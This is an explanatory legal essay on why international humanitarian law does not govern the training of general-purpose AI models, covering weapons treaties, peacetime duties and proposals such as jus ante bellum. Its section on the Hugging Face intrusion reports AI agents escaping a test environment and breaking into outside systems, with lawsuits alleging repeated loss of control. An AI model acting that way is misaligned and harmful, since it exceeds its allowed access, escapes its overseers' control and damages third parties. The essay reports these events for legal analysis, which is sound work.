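# Why international humanitarian law does not reach the development of general-purpose AI

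## What is international humanitarian law, and why look to it for limits on AI?

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the set of treaties and customary rules that limit how states and armed groups fight, and that protect people who are not, or are no longer, fighting, including civilians, the wounded and prisoners of war. Soldiers and their lawyers often call it the law of armed conflict or the law of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes these rules and helps victims of war, describes them in its factsheet *What Is International Humanitarian Law?* as a balance between humanitarian concerns and military requirements. The people who drafted IHL accepted that wars happen and that soldiers kill other soldiers in them, and they tried to limit the damage.

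A separate body of law governs whether a state may go to war. The UN Charter forbids states to use armed force against each other, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. IHL applies once fighting has begun, and it binds every side equally, whoever started the war and for whatever reason. A pilot flying for the aggressor owes the civilians below the same care as a pilot flying for the victim. Because of this separation, no rule of IHL restricts a technology on the grounds that it makes war more likely or upsets the balance between great powers, even when it does.

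### Where the rules come from

Henry Dunant, a Swiss man who happened to be in the area, saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in June 1859. Yordanova writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Armed Conflicts* that over 300,000 soldiers fought for fifteen hours, leaving 6,000 dead and more than 35,000 wounded or missing. Dunant wrote a book about it and campaigned for an impartial body to care for the wounded, which became the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 1863. The first Geneva Convention followed a year later and required armies to treat the wounded of either side and leave medical staff alone.

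The law on weapons began separately. The Russian military had invented a bullet for use against ammunition wagons, and a modified version soon caused terrible wounds in people. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, states renounced the use in war of explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams. They reasoned in the preamble that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, and that disabling soldiers is enough for that. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 extended the limits on weapons, and after the gas attacks of the First World War states agreed a protocol against poison gas in 1925. Yordanova reads this history as a pattern in which states agree treaties after a weapon has caused injuries, which is awkward for people who want rules on AI before it causes harm.

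Lawyers still sort the rules into "Geneva law" and "Hague law". According to the ICRC's online casebook, the distinction depends on who has the person or object in their power. Geneva law protects people whom the enemy holds, such as prisoners or the inhabitants of an occupied town. Hague law governs the choice of weapons, tactics and targets in fighting. Geneva law applies when an army demolishes a house in territory it controls, but Hague law applies if it shells the same house from across the front line. Most of the argument about military AI concerns Hague law.

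The names are now a little misleading, because the main text on the conduct of hostilities is a Geneva treaty. All states have accepted the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which cover the wounded on land, the wounded and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians. Additional Protocol I of 1977 supplements them for wars between states and contains the modern rules on targeting and new weapons. Additional Protocol II supplements them more modestly for civil wars. 175 states had ratified Protocol I by June 2025, according to the Wikipedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, which matters here because many leading AI companies are American.

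Customary law fills part of that gap. It consists of rules that states generally follow and regard as law, and in principle it binds every state, including those that did not join a treaty. A 2005 ICRC study found that custom also supplies more rules for civil wars than the treaties do. But customary rules have no ratification list, so a lawyer has to show from the practice of states that each rule exists.

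Diplomats have held their main talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980. It has a framework convention with general provisions and five protocols on particular weapons: fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left in the ground after a war. Any party may propose a further protocol, which makes the treaty attractive for dealing with new technology. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists the parties' main duties, and nearly all of them concern the use of a weapon. The list also includes bans on transferring blinding lasers and certain mines, but it does not mention research or manufacture. The CCW has 128 parties, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), and they decide by consensus,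 so a single government can block a new protocol.

### What the rules require of an attacker

Suppose a commander wants to bomb an ammunition depot at the edge of a village. The principle of distinction allows attacks on combatants and military objectives, and forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The depot clearly qualifies. The village school would too, if the enemy had moved its headquarters there. A building's use usually matters more than its type, which is why, according to the ICRC's casebook, nobody has been able to draw up an exhaustive list of military objectives.

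The next requirement is proportionality. The commander must estimate the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that the strike would cause, and must not attack if these would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage expected. The estimate must include indirect harm that the commander can reasonably foresee, such as harm to hospital patients if the blast will also cut the hospital's water main. There is no formula for weighing lives against military advantage, and two honest commanders can disagree.

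Even a proportionate strike requires precautions. The commander must do what is feasible to verify that the target is a depot, warn the villagers where possible, and consider whether striking at another time or with another weapon would spare more of them. The defending side also has duties, such as keeping its depots out of densely populated areas.

A further rule protects the soldiers guarding the depot by prohibiting weapons, and ways of using them, that are of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. This treaty rule follows the reasoning of the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration. An attacker may lawfully kill the guards, but not with a weapon that adds to their suffering without any military benefit.

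Lawyers assess an attack under these rules by what the attacker knew and intended beforehand, not by the outcome alone. A destroyed school does not prove a violation until someone establishes what the attacker was aiming at and what he had reason to believe. Software that shapes such beliefs is therefore closely tied to what the law assesses. But the targeting rules address people who decide on, plan or defend against an attack, and an engineer adjusting the training of a language model does none of these.

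### Weapons bans, and why they attract people worried about AI

Disarmament treaties, by contrast, ban or limit the making and possession of a weapon, in peace as well as in war. The full title of the 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines covers their use, stockpiling, production and transfer, and the biological and chemical weapons conventions name development too. Sources disagree on whether these treaties belong to IHL. The ICRC includes them in its list of IHL treaties, while Yang (2025), in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, a paper for an international commission on military AI, treats arms control as a separate branch. This difference in classification explains a good deal of the disagreement over whether IHL can restrict research. People who count the biological weapons convention as IHL will find it obvious that it can, while those who have only the Geneva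 Conventions in mind will find it obvious that it cannot.

Campaigners won bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 with humanitarian arguments, such as that a buried mine can maim a child as easily as a soldier and goes on maiming people after the war is over. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the coalition Stop Killer Robots now argue in the same way about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the three groups warn of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and a loss of accountability, and ask for a new CCW protocol. People who want wider limits on AI have reasons to find this record encouraging. It includes binding treaties, one of which banned blinding lasers in 1995, before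 anyone had used them in war. Some people are also involved in both debates. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on the risks of advanced AI in general, was among those who criticized the CCW's parties for agreeing in November 2026 to spend two more years on an instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), from A News, reports that the instrument's legal force was still undecided.

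The treaty bans on mines, cluster bombs and blinding lasers are weaker precedents for limiting general-purpose AI than they look. Those weapons are built to injure people, and each causes a characteristic injury that campaigners can photograph. A model that drafts letters and debugs code isn't built to injure anyone and has no characteristic injury to photograph.

### From a training run to a list of targets

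Suppose a private laboratory in a country at peace trains a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many kinds of task, and sells access to businesses and the public. The most capable models of this kind are called frontier models. Later, a defence ministry buys access, and its contractors connect the model to drone video and intercepted messages to build a tool that proposes targets for an officer to approve or reject. The ministry's country then goes to war, and its officers use the tool.

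The model is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The finished tool is a decision-support system because it informs a military decision but leaves the final choice to a person. If it also launched the strike without a person approving the target, it would be part of an autonomous weapon system.

Nobody seriously disputes that IHL governs the officers' use of the tool in the war. The ICRC states in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI that the law applies to all means and methods of warfare, including AI, and Antonio Coco reports a consensus among states on this point in the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025). An officer using the software must still distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions. The dispute is about whether IHL also applies earlier,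 when the laboratory trains the model.

### Three limits in one argument

The argument that IHL cannot reach the training run rests on three limits. IHL applies in armed conflict, regulates the use of weapons and tactics, and binds states and the other parties to a conflict. The laboratory is a civilian company doing research in a country at peace, so it breaks no rule of IHL by training the model, whatever a ministry does with it afterwards.

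Each premise has decent support. The usual definition of armed conflict comes from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which required either armed force between states or protracted armed violence involving organised armed groups. Running a data centre involves neither. According to the ICRC's factsheet, IHL applies only in armed conflict, "apart from a few obligations" that states must carry out in peacetime, such as passing the necessary laws and teaching the rules to their armed forces.

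The basic rule on weapons in Additional Protocol I fairly plainly addresses use, making it unlawful to "employ" weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. But the next article, Article 36, requires a state to assess the legality of a new weapon, means or method of warfare during its study and development. Coco also points to a 2024 UN General Assembly resolution under which international law applies to military AI at every stage, from research to review after use. The resolution qualifies the focus on use only modestly for AI laboratories, because it concerns AI in the military domain, and a company training a model for the general market is not obviously working in that domain.

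Coco summarises the draft text from the CCW talks as placing obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. Companies are not on that list. The ICRC regards technology firms as civilian on the face of it and "encourages" them to assess how armed forces might use their products, wording that implies no duty. The list does include individuals, however, and a company employee can in principle commit a war crime.

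All three limits have exceptions, but any one limit that holds is enough to place the laboratory outside IHL, and an exception to one may leave the others standing. Article 36 applies in peacetime and covers development, but it is addressed to states. The law of war crimes reaches individuals, but only for conduct with a link, or nexus, to an armed conflict. To bring the training run under IHL, a critic of the argument needs either a single rule that avoids all three limits or a duty that a state can meet only by regulating the laboratory. The second option looks more promising, since governments routinely put international obligations into domestic law, which binds companies in peacetime.

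## When does humanitarian law apply, and what does it demand in peacetime?

The first of the three limits is timing. The four Geneva Conventions apply in armed conflict, but none of them defines the term. Two articles that appear in all four, known as Common Articles 2 and 3, describe when the rules start to apply. Common Article 2 covers declared wars, any other armed conflict between states that have joined the Conventions, and the occupation of territory, even if the occupying army meets no resistance. It also refers to provisions that states must implement in peacetime. Common Article 3 covers conflicts "not of an international character", such as civil wars, and requires each side to give a minimum of humane treatment to people who take no part in the fighting.

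### What counts as an armed conflict

Courts take their working definition of armed conflict from the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb whom the Yugoslavia tribunal prosecuted for crimes in Bosnia. Tadić argued that no armed conflict had existed at the time and place of the alleged crimes, so the appeal judges had to define the term. Their 1995 answer was the two-part test mentioned earlier: armed force between states, or "protracted armed violence" between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups. The definition appears in *Temporal scope*, a page of extracts from the IRMCT, the UN body that took over the tribunal's remaining work.

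Humanitarian law has a low threshold for conflicts between states. The ICRC takes the view in its 2025 commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention that the force need not reach any particular intensity, and Michael Schmitt, a specialist in this law, agrees in Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC's GC IV 2025 Commentary*. On that view, a brief exchange of fire across a border is enough. Within a state, the violence must be protracted and the groups organised, so riots and isolated shootings do not qualify. A committee of the International Law Association (2010) reported the smallest clash it could find that a court, state or scholar had called an armed conflict, a thirty-hour battle between Argentine forces and organised militants that caused casualties and property damage.

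This test is hard to apply to cyber operations. If a state's operation injures people in another state or physically destroys something there, experts generally accept that an armed conflict exists, and a growing number of governments agree. It is unsettled whether one exists if the operation only stops a network from working. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records that its experts disagreed about whether a loss of function makes an operation an "attack", and that those who thought it could disagreed about how much loss is needed. Most cyber operations are also too mild to start a civil war in the legal sense. Schmitt adds that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the law of armed conflict among the members of a group that exists only online.

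Once a conflict between states exists, IHL applies throughout their territory until they make peace, whether or not anyone is fighting there. This somewhat weakens the first limit, because a laboratory whose country is fighting another state abroad is already on territory where IHL applies.

In that case, the nexus requirement keeps the training run outside the law. In the Prlić case of 2017, the tribunal's appeal judges held that the Geneva Conventions' regime for grave breaches covered crimes anywhere in Bosnia and Herzegovina, even far from active combat, as long as they were closely connected with the conflict. The Case Matrix Network, which compiles case law on international crimes, gives the usual formula for war crimes in civil wars as conduct that "took place in the context of and was associated with" the conflict. A shopkeeper who kills a business rival during a war commits an ordinary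 murder. Likewise, a laboratory that trains a chatbot for paying customers during a war does nothing connected with the fighting. A contractor that adapts the same model to drone footage from the front, for use there, is much more likely to meet the nexus requirement.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities and had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks for the tests. *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (The Straits Times) reports that the models left their closed test environment, which the developers had not anticipated, and attacked Hugging Face over the internet. According to *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026),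 Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without naming OpenAI's models, and OpenAI acknowledged their role a few days later. On 30 July, Anthropic revealed that three of its own models had broken into three websites during testing.

The break-in did real harm, but IHL did not apply to it. Common Article 2 requires states on both sides, and here one private company's software broke into another private company's computers. Even if a government had sent the agents against a foreign company, a break-in that injured nobody and physically damaged nothing would have been the kind of case the Tallinn experts could not settle.

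Common Article 3 doesn't apply to the intrusion either. There was no armed violence, let alone protracted armed violence. The coordinated agents also weren't an armed group, even if they were arguably at least as organised as many militias, because an armed group under this law consists of people who can receive orders and face discipline for breaking the rules. Nor was the intrusion part of another war, which would have supplied the nexus.

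IHL would have applied if a state at war had used the same agents against an enemy hospital. The Fourth Geneva Convention obliges the parties to a conflict to respect and protect civilian hospitals. The ICRC reads this as making it unlawful to disrupt a hospital's computer systems or delete the medical data it needs, even without physical damage. Whether IHL applies depends on an act's connection to an armed conflict as well as on the damage, so AI systems could cause a great deal of harm in peacetime without triggering it.

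Domestic law does apply to the Hugging Face incident, but it fits awkwardly. Unauthorised access to a computer is an offence in the United States, but Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that prosecutors would have to show at least recklessness. Other experts thought a civil claim was more promising, but they disagreed about whether a company should pay for whatever its escaped agents do or only if it had been careless.

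Courts may now hear both kinds of argument, in cases that do not require an armed conflict. An AI safety group called LASST sued OpenAI over the incident, as Sunil reported on 1 October in *OpenAI sued over AI agents' alleged hack of Hugging Face* (2026). California sued in November, alleging that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026).

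### Duties that begin before a war

If the laboratory's country is at peace, a critic of the first limit has to find a rule of IHL that already applies then. Asaf Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University, looks for such rules in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025). He begins his discussion of IHL with the problem that, under the general law of state responsibility, a state breaches an obligation only if the obligation bound it when it acted. A careless design choice made in peacetime therefore does not breach a rule that applies only in war, even if it later causes civilian deaths.

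Lubin then examines four duties that apply in peacetime, or that lawyers have interpreted that way. The best known is the weapons review under Article 36. The others are teaching the law, protecting a state's own civilians from attack, and taking constant care to spare civilians. He thinks all four are too weak to control how states prepare for war with new technology, and they constrain a civilian laboratory even less.

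**Instruction in the law** is the clearest of the three peacetime duties. Article 47 of the First Geneva Convention requires states, in peace and in war, to spread knowledge of the Convention as widely as possible and to teach it in military training and, if possible, in civilian education. The widest reading links this duty to the broader undertaking in Common Article 1 to respect the Conventions and ensure respect for them. Lubin cites Elizabeth Stubbins Bates's objection that the treaties give states little guidance on how to teach the law, and that scholars have given the duty little attention. As a result, states' practice varies.

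Under this duty, a conscientious government might offer a course on the Geneva Conventions to engineers at a laboratory training a general-purpose civilian model. The course could do some good, particularly if some of the engineers later move to defence work. But the government could meet the duty in full without affecting any decision about the model. The model's training data probably includes the Conventions, but that does not count as instruction, because the duty is to teach people.

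Article 58 of Additional Protocol I sets out the precautions defenders must take against the effects of attacks. Parties to a conflict must, "to the maximum extent feasible", move civilians under their control away from military objectives, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions against the dangers of military operations. Jensen's *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas* (2017) observes that lawyers have written much less about these duties than about the attacker's.

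The practical argument for applying Article 58 in peacetime is that states build most of their bases, bunkers and shelters before a war, and a general who inherits a barracks in the middle of a city can do little about it once the fighting starts. Lubin goes further, imagining future readings that would restrict a state from planting autonomous weapons or malicious software in foreign territory and networks before a war, wherever it has civilians under its control. He admits that this is purely theoretical. Some participants in an ICRC expert meeting agreed that Article 58 already constrains certain peacetime cyber activity, but they didn't specify which.

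The main obstacle to applying the duty in peacetime is its text, which addresses parties to a conflict. Diakonia, a Swedish organisation that runs an IHL centre, describes the duty the same way. In peacetime there are no such parties, so a government that puts a barracks in a city may be making a future breach likely without yet committing one. The word "feasible" leaves it further room for excuses.

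Even on the generous reading, Article 58 has little to do with training a model. If armed forces moved their targeting software into a commercial data centre, the building might become a military objective, and Article 58 would be a reason to run that software away from housing. A laboratory training its own model there would not normally make the building a target. In either case, the rule concerns where computers are located and who lives near them, so it gives a government no reason to examine what the model can do.

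**Constant care.** Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I is the most promising of the three for applying humanitarian law to software. It requires that "constant care shall be taken to spare the civilian population", as well as individual civilians and civilian objects, in military operations. Military operations are a wider category than attacks, so the duty can cover work done well before an attack.

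In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Lubin sets out the widest reading of the duty of constant care. He argues that "constant" means without limits in time, so the duty applies in peace as well as war. In his reading, it covers intelligence and data work by anyone, including private contractors, who means the work to advance combat, and it protects against losses of privacy and other digital rights. One of his examples is a "target bank", a store of records on places that an army might bomb. Armies prepare these in peacetime so that they have targets ready on the first day of a war. A building that an analyst recorded as a weapons store may since have become a kindergarten, so constant care would require someone to keep checking the records.

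Lubin applies the same reasoning to the design of AI. Israeli programs such as "The Gospel" and "The Alchemist" depended on years of data collection, and he wants armies to build constant care into the design of such tools through routine weapons reviews and human rights assessments. None of the three duties comes closer than this to regulating AI development.

But the opening words of Article 57(1) limit the duty to "the conduct of military operations", and "constant" could just as naturally mean throughout an operation as at all times. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a guide from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, likewise ties the duty to planning or carrying out a military operation. Schmitt, whom Lubin quotes, thinks it is uncertain what the duty requires in concrete situations. He also considers it an open question whether Article 57(1) restates customary law, which matters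 because the United States has not ratified the Protocol. Lubin answers that it definitely does, citing a remark by the Yugoslavia tribunal that no state appeared to contest the article. He concedes that his rules on data protection and cybersecurity are progressive interpretations of a 1977 text.

Even if Lubin is right on every point, his reading depends on what he calls a proximity test, which is based on how closely an activity relates to combat. A contractor labelling drone images for a targeting tool passes easily, but a laboratory collecting web pages, books and code to train a model for office workers does not, because it isn't collecting them to advance combat.

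The hard case is when a ministry later adapts that model for war. Lubin acknowledges that data collected for other purposes raises complex questions when it later becomes useful to an army, and that these call for case-by-case analysis. The most natural answer is that the duty begins when the ministry adapts the model. The ministry would have to find out what the model gets wrong and test it for the intended task, and it could refuse to buy if the laboratory would not provide the necessary information. That might give the laboratory a commercial reason to keep better records, but it would not retroactively make the original training a military operation.

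### Emberstrike and the law of preparing for war

Lubin illustrates the problem with an invented fleet of AI-powered drones called Emberstrike. Engineers program it in peacetime to operate semi-autonomously in a contested city, but train it mostly on records of past fighting in open countryside. Over the city, it flags people repairing rooftop antennas or clearing debris as possible enemies. It produces so many alerts that the officers who are supposed to approve each strike cannot examine them properly. They start to trust the system's recommendations and authorise strikes on incomplete information.

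A person still formally decides, but the engineers have already determined much of the outcome by choosing the data and the rate of alerts. Lubin calls the system grotesquely flawed and says he exaggerated it on purpose. He thinks using it in battle would surely violate the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Those rules bind the state that deploys the system, but only once the war starts, which may be years after the engineers made their choices.

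The peacetime duties partly close that gap. A state party to Additional Protocol I would have to review Emberstrike, and a reviewer who tested it over a town instead of a field ought to find the fault. On Lubin's reading of constant care, the designers' choice of data could also be challenged. Training in the law might make an officer slower to approve the four-hundredth alert of the day, but it would do little to offset an interface that sends so many.

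Emberstrike is an easier case than a general-purpose model because its makers knew from the start that they were building a weapon for use over a city. Suppose instead that a contractor builds the drones' recognition software on a commercial model that is bad at telling a man with an antenna from a man with a rifle because its training data contained few aerial pictures of either. The laboratory's choice of data contributed to the deaths, although nobody there chose the data with a war in mind.

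Lubin proposes developing a law of preparation for war, or *jus ante bellum*. Moral philosophers and theologians coined the term to extend just war theory, which has traditionally covered starting and fighting wars. The philosopher Harry van der Linden asked how states should prepare for possible conflicts so that they start, fight and end wars only justly. Lubin wants international lawyers to take up that question and to consider whether developing and later deploying a tool like Emberstrike could count as one continuous violation. A state, or even an individual, could then be responsible from the design stage.

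Some existing law does cover preparation for war. Massing troops on a border can be an unlawful threat of force under the UN Charter, and the International Criminal Court's statute makes it a crime to plan or prepare an act of aggression. Lubin thinks neither can govern the design of military software, because the Charter rules are too underdeveloped and the threshold for the crime is too high.

Lubin leaves the form of the new law open. States might agree a treaty on some technologies, but he expects that lawyers would more often use the idea to interpret existing rules more broadly. He also doesn't settle what counts as preparation for war, who would monitor work that governments keep secret, or how to hold companies accountable. Roger Wertheimer, a philosopher whom Lubin cites, complains that writers on *jus ante bellum* seem to have started with prescriptions they wanted to promote and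 then presented them as principles. Lubin himself says the project has an "anti-positivist agenda", acknowledging that it departs from existing law.

It probably would not cover a laboratory that is not preparing for war. Lubin divides war preparations into developing and stockpiling arms, positioning forces, producing intelligence, and training soldiers. A company that trains a model to draft contracts and write code is doing none of these, and the developers he has in mind are mostly armed forces and defence contractors.

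A broader definition could include any work with foreseeable military uses. It would cover frontier laboratories, which can foresee that armed forces will want their models, but it would also cover the makers of computer chips, lorries and weather forecasts. A law of war preparation that broad would be a law of industry in general. Existing treaties cannot be read that way on Lubin's own terms, because he accepts that any new reading must stay anchored in a treaty's text, structure and purpose. States could write the broader definition into a new treaty, but they would be agreeing to regulate civilian technology, which they could do without any theory of preparing for war.

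If the laboratory signs a contract to adapt its model for use in choosing targets, however, that work is preparation for war on any sensible definition, and Lubin's proposal would cover it. But the laboratory has usually finished training the general model before it signs such a contract.

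## Does it restrict developing a technology or only using it in war?

The second limit on humanitarian law, that it restricts what armed forces do with weapons but not the research behind them, depends mostly on which acts each treaty prohibits. A government that has promised only not to use a weapon may still develop, test and stockpile it.

A ban on using a weapon in war can leave countries free to develop and stockpile it. In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, made the nerve gas tabun while looking for better insecticides. Germany had by then joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of poison gas in war. The German army took up the discovery and stockpiled thousands of tonnes of tabun during the Second World War, but never used it in battle. Neither the research nor the stockpile breached the Protocol, though manufacturing tabun violated the Treaty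 of Versailles, which had disarmed Germany in particular.

### The verbs in nine treaties

Later treaties vary a good deal in how far back from the battlefield they reach. States agreed the 1976 convention on environmental modification after the United States had seeded clouds over Indochina to wash out enemy supply routes. The nuclear ban treaty of 2017 forbids nuclear weapons outright, although no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The operative words of these two treaties and seven others are:

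| Treaty | Operative words | What the ban covers |
|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg Declaration, 1868 | "renounce, in case of war among themselves, the employment" of small explosive projectiles | Use in war |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | prohibits "the use in war" of poisonous gases, and of bacteriological methods | Use in war |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" | Development onwards |
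| Environmental modification convention, 1976 | not to "engage in military or any other hostile use" | Hostile use |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | never to "develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain", transfer or use | Development onwards |
| CCW protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | "prohibited to employ"; "shall not transfer" | Use and transfer |
| Mine Ban Convention, 1997 | never to use, or to "develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile, retain or transfer" | Development onwards |
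| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | the same verbs as for mines | Development onwards |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | never to "develop, test, produce, manufacture, otherwise acquire, possess or stockpile", transfer, use or threaten to use | Development onwards |

Humanitarian law regulates more than use if it includes disarmament treaties, as the ICRC holds. Five of the nine treaties forbid development. The main article of the biological convention doesn't mention use, which the 1925 Protocol already covered. The older treaties and the general rules on targeting and unnecessary suffering do regulate only use. The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons also answered a question about their threat or use.

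Under the laser protocol, a state may develop, build and store a blinding laser, but may not fire or sell it. The environmental convention restricts only use, but it covers any hostile use, including use outside a war. A rule can therefore apply in peacetime without restricting development.

Even the five treaties that ban development do not list research among the forbidden acts, and the chemical convention allows states to hold toxic chemicals for purposes that include research. None of the five defines when research becomes development. Designing a warhead is clearly development, while measuring how a toxin binds to a nerve cell is probably still research. Only two of the five cover American laboratories, because the United States has joined the biological and chemical conventions but not the treaties on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons.

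The civilian value of a technology explains this pattern better than the date of the treaty does. Landmines have almost no civilian use, so governments could ban them from development onwards without disturbing other work. Hospitals and factories need lasers, chemicals and microbes, so a treaty that restricts these needs a test to separate weapons from other uses.

### Designed to blind, or held for a hostile purpose

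The laser protocol applies a design test. Its ban covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether blinding is their only combat function or "one of their combat functions." Without the second phrase, a manufacturer could try to avoid the ban by adding a rangefinder to a blinding weapon and claiming that it had a second function.

The test also applies only to "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses, so a laser built to attack gunsights and other optical equipment is lawful even if it sometimes blinds the person looking through them. The protocol excludes blinding that is an incidental effect of a legitimate military laser. Armies must take feasible precautions against such accidents, but that duty again concerns how they use lasers. None of these rules restricts an engineer developing a surgical laser or a rangefinder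 for tanks.

The landmine treaty's definition also uses a design test. It covers a mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", which leaves out mines designed to be set off by vehicles. Design tests are fairly easy to apply because an inspector can take the object apart and see what it is for.

Design is a much less useful test for chemicals. The same chlorine that purifies drinking water can kill people in trenches, and thiodiglycol can be used to make either ink or mustard gas. The biological and chemical weapons conventions therefore ban or permit an agent according to the purpose for which someone holds it. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion, which is unrelated to general-purpose AI.

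The biological convention bans microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive medicine, protection or other peaceful purposes. The chemical convention counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone, so an army may hold toxic rocket fuel.

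Schrader could have kept looking for insecticides under these words, but the army could not have turned tabun into a weapon. The test would also have covered tabun on the day he made it, without anyone amending a list of banned substances. People who worry about AI have good reason to like this feature, since a list of dangerous models would be out of date within months.

Purposes are easy to hide, however. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a large weapons programme for years, much of it through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The convention's wording about types and quantities helps a little, because outsiders can use it to infer purpose from something measurable. A clinic with a few vials of very dilute botulinum toxin is probably treating patients, but a barrel of the toxin would be far more than treatment requires.

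### Where a general-purpose model falls

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose systems by how developers train them. Someone building a hiring tool starts with a task and examples of correct answers. A developer of a general-purpose language model instead hides words in a huge body of text and trains the model to predict them. The model forms an internal representation that it can apply to tasks nobody trained it for. Others may later adapt the model through fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, and the original developers may not know that this is happening or why.

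A general-purpose model does not meet the design test, because its developers have not specifically designed it for combat. The protocol's phrase about one combat function among several does not change this, because it applies only to things that are already weapons. If a contractor builds a targeting tool on the model, the contractor has designed that tool for combat. A treaty that banned tools of that type could cover the contractor's work from the start, but not the laboratory's earlier training run.

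Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites reports that US forces chose priority targets in Iran with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that had integrated Anthropic's Claude models. Maven is a military product, but Claude is also available for civilian tasks such as spreadsheet work. A test based on what each was designed for would classify Maven as military and Claude as general-purpose, even while they ran as one system.

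The purpose test looks more promising because it can apply separately to each holder of a model. A treaty with this test could allow a laboratory to keep a model for paying customers while forbidding a defence ministry to hold an identical copy for a banned purpose. Training the model would be unlawful only if the laboratory did it for that banned purpose. Wang and colleagues say that general-purpose systems "lack a shared purpose". Under the chemical convention's wording, a laboratory that intends its model for office work, programming and homework would be well within the permitted purposes.

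Knowing that something could be used in war isn't the same as holding it for that use. Chlorine manufacturers know that chlorine can be used as a weapon, and a laboratory likewise knows that armed forces will want its model, and may already have some of them as customers. The case would be harder if a laboratory trained its next model partly to win a targeting contract, and here the comparison with chemicals starts to break down. If a factory has ten tonnes of a chemical and sets aside nine for ink and one for mustard gas, an inspector can object to the one. Nobody can divide a model's capabilities that way, because the same internal representation serves both the novelist and the targeting officer.

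General-purpose AI also has no good equivalent of the barrel of toxin. The nearest measurable quantities are the size of a model and the computing power used to train it. Wang and colleagues write that regulators use these quantities because they are easy to define and measure, but that they are poor proxies for the harm particular applications might do. One would expect a very large training run from a company building a weapon and also from a company building a better office assistant.

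The deeper difficulty is that a purpose test works only if states agree on which purposes to forbid. States had already agreed that poisoning people is an unacceptable way to fight, so the conventions could treat nearly every hostile use of toxicity as forbidden. They have no such agreement about AI. Using software to choose targets is lawful if the attack complies with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Most of the other tasks that armies want language models to do are also lawful. Copying the chemical convention's wording into an AI treaty would achieve very little until states decided which military purposes to ban.

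The existing conventions may still affect general-purpose models indirectly. Suppose a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. Article IV of the biological convention obliges each party to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons on its territory. A government could reasonably conclude that those measures include requiring AI laboratories to test their models for such abilities and block the dangerous answers. A critic of the three limits could cite this duty, since it applies in peacetime, covers development and may require a state to regulate a company. But the weapon here is the pathogen, not the model, so the convention would give the government a reason to control only one hazardous capability of the model, and it leaves the government to decide which measures are necessary.

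### Afina's case for starting in the laboratory

The opposing view is that rules on use already govern development, because an army cannot obey them in an attack if engineers ignored them when building its systems. Afina (2024) develops this view for AI in military targeting in her University of Essex doctoral thesis, *Combat Code Compliance*. She covers the stages before deployment, from the first concept through design and training to testing, and wants legal compliance "by design".

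Training data illustrates Afina's argument. Suppose engineers train a targeting tool only on pictures of soldiers in standard uniforms, and an army then uses it against fighters who dress like farmers. The tool cannot reliably tell fighters from farmers, and an officer who has only a few minutes to approve a strike cannot fix that. The problem had to be dealt with when the data was chosen. Afina therefore relates the diversity of training data to the rule of distinction, and its accuracy to the duty to take precautions.

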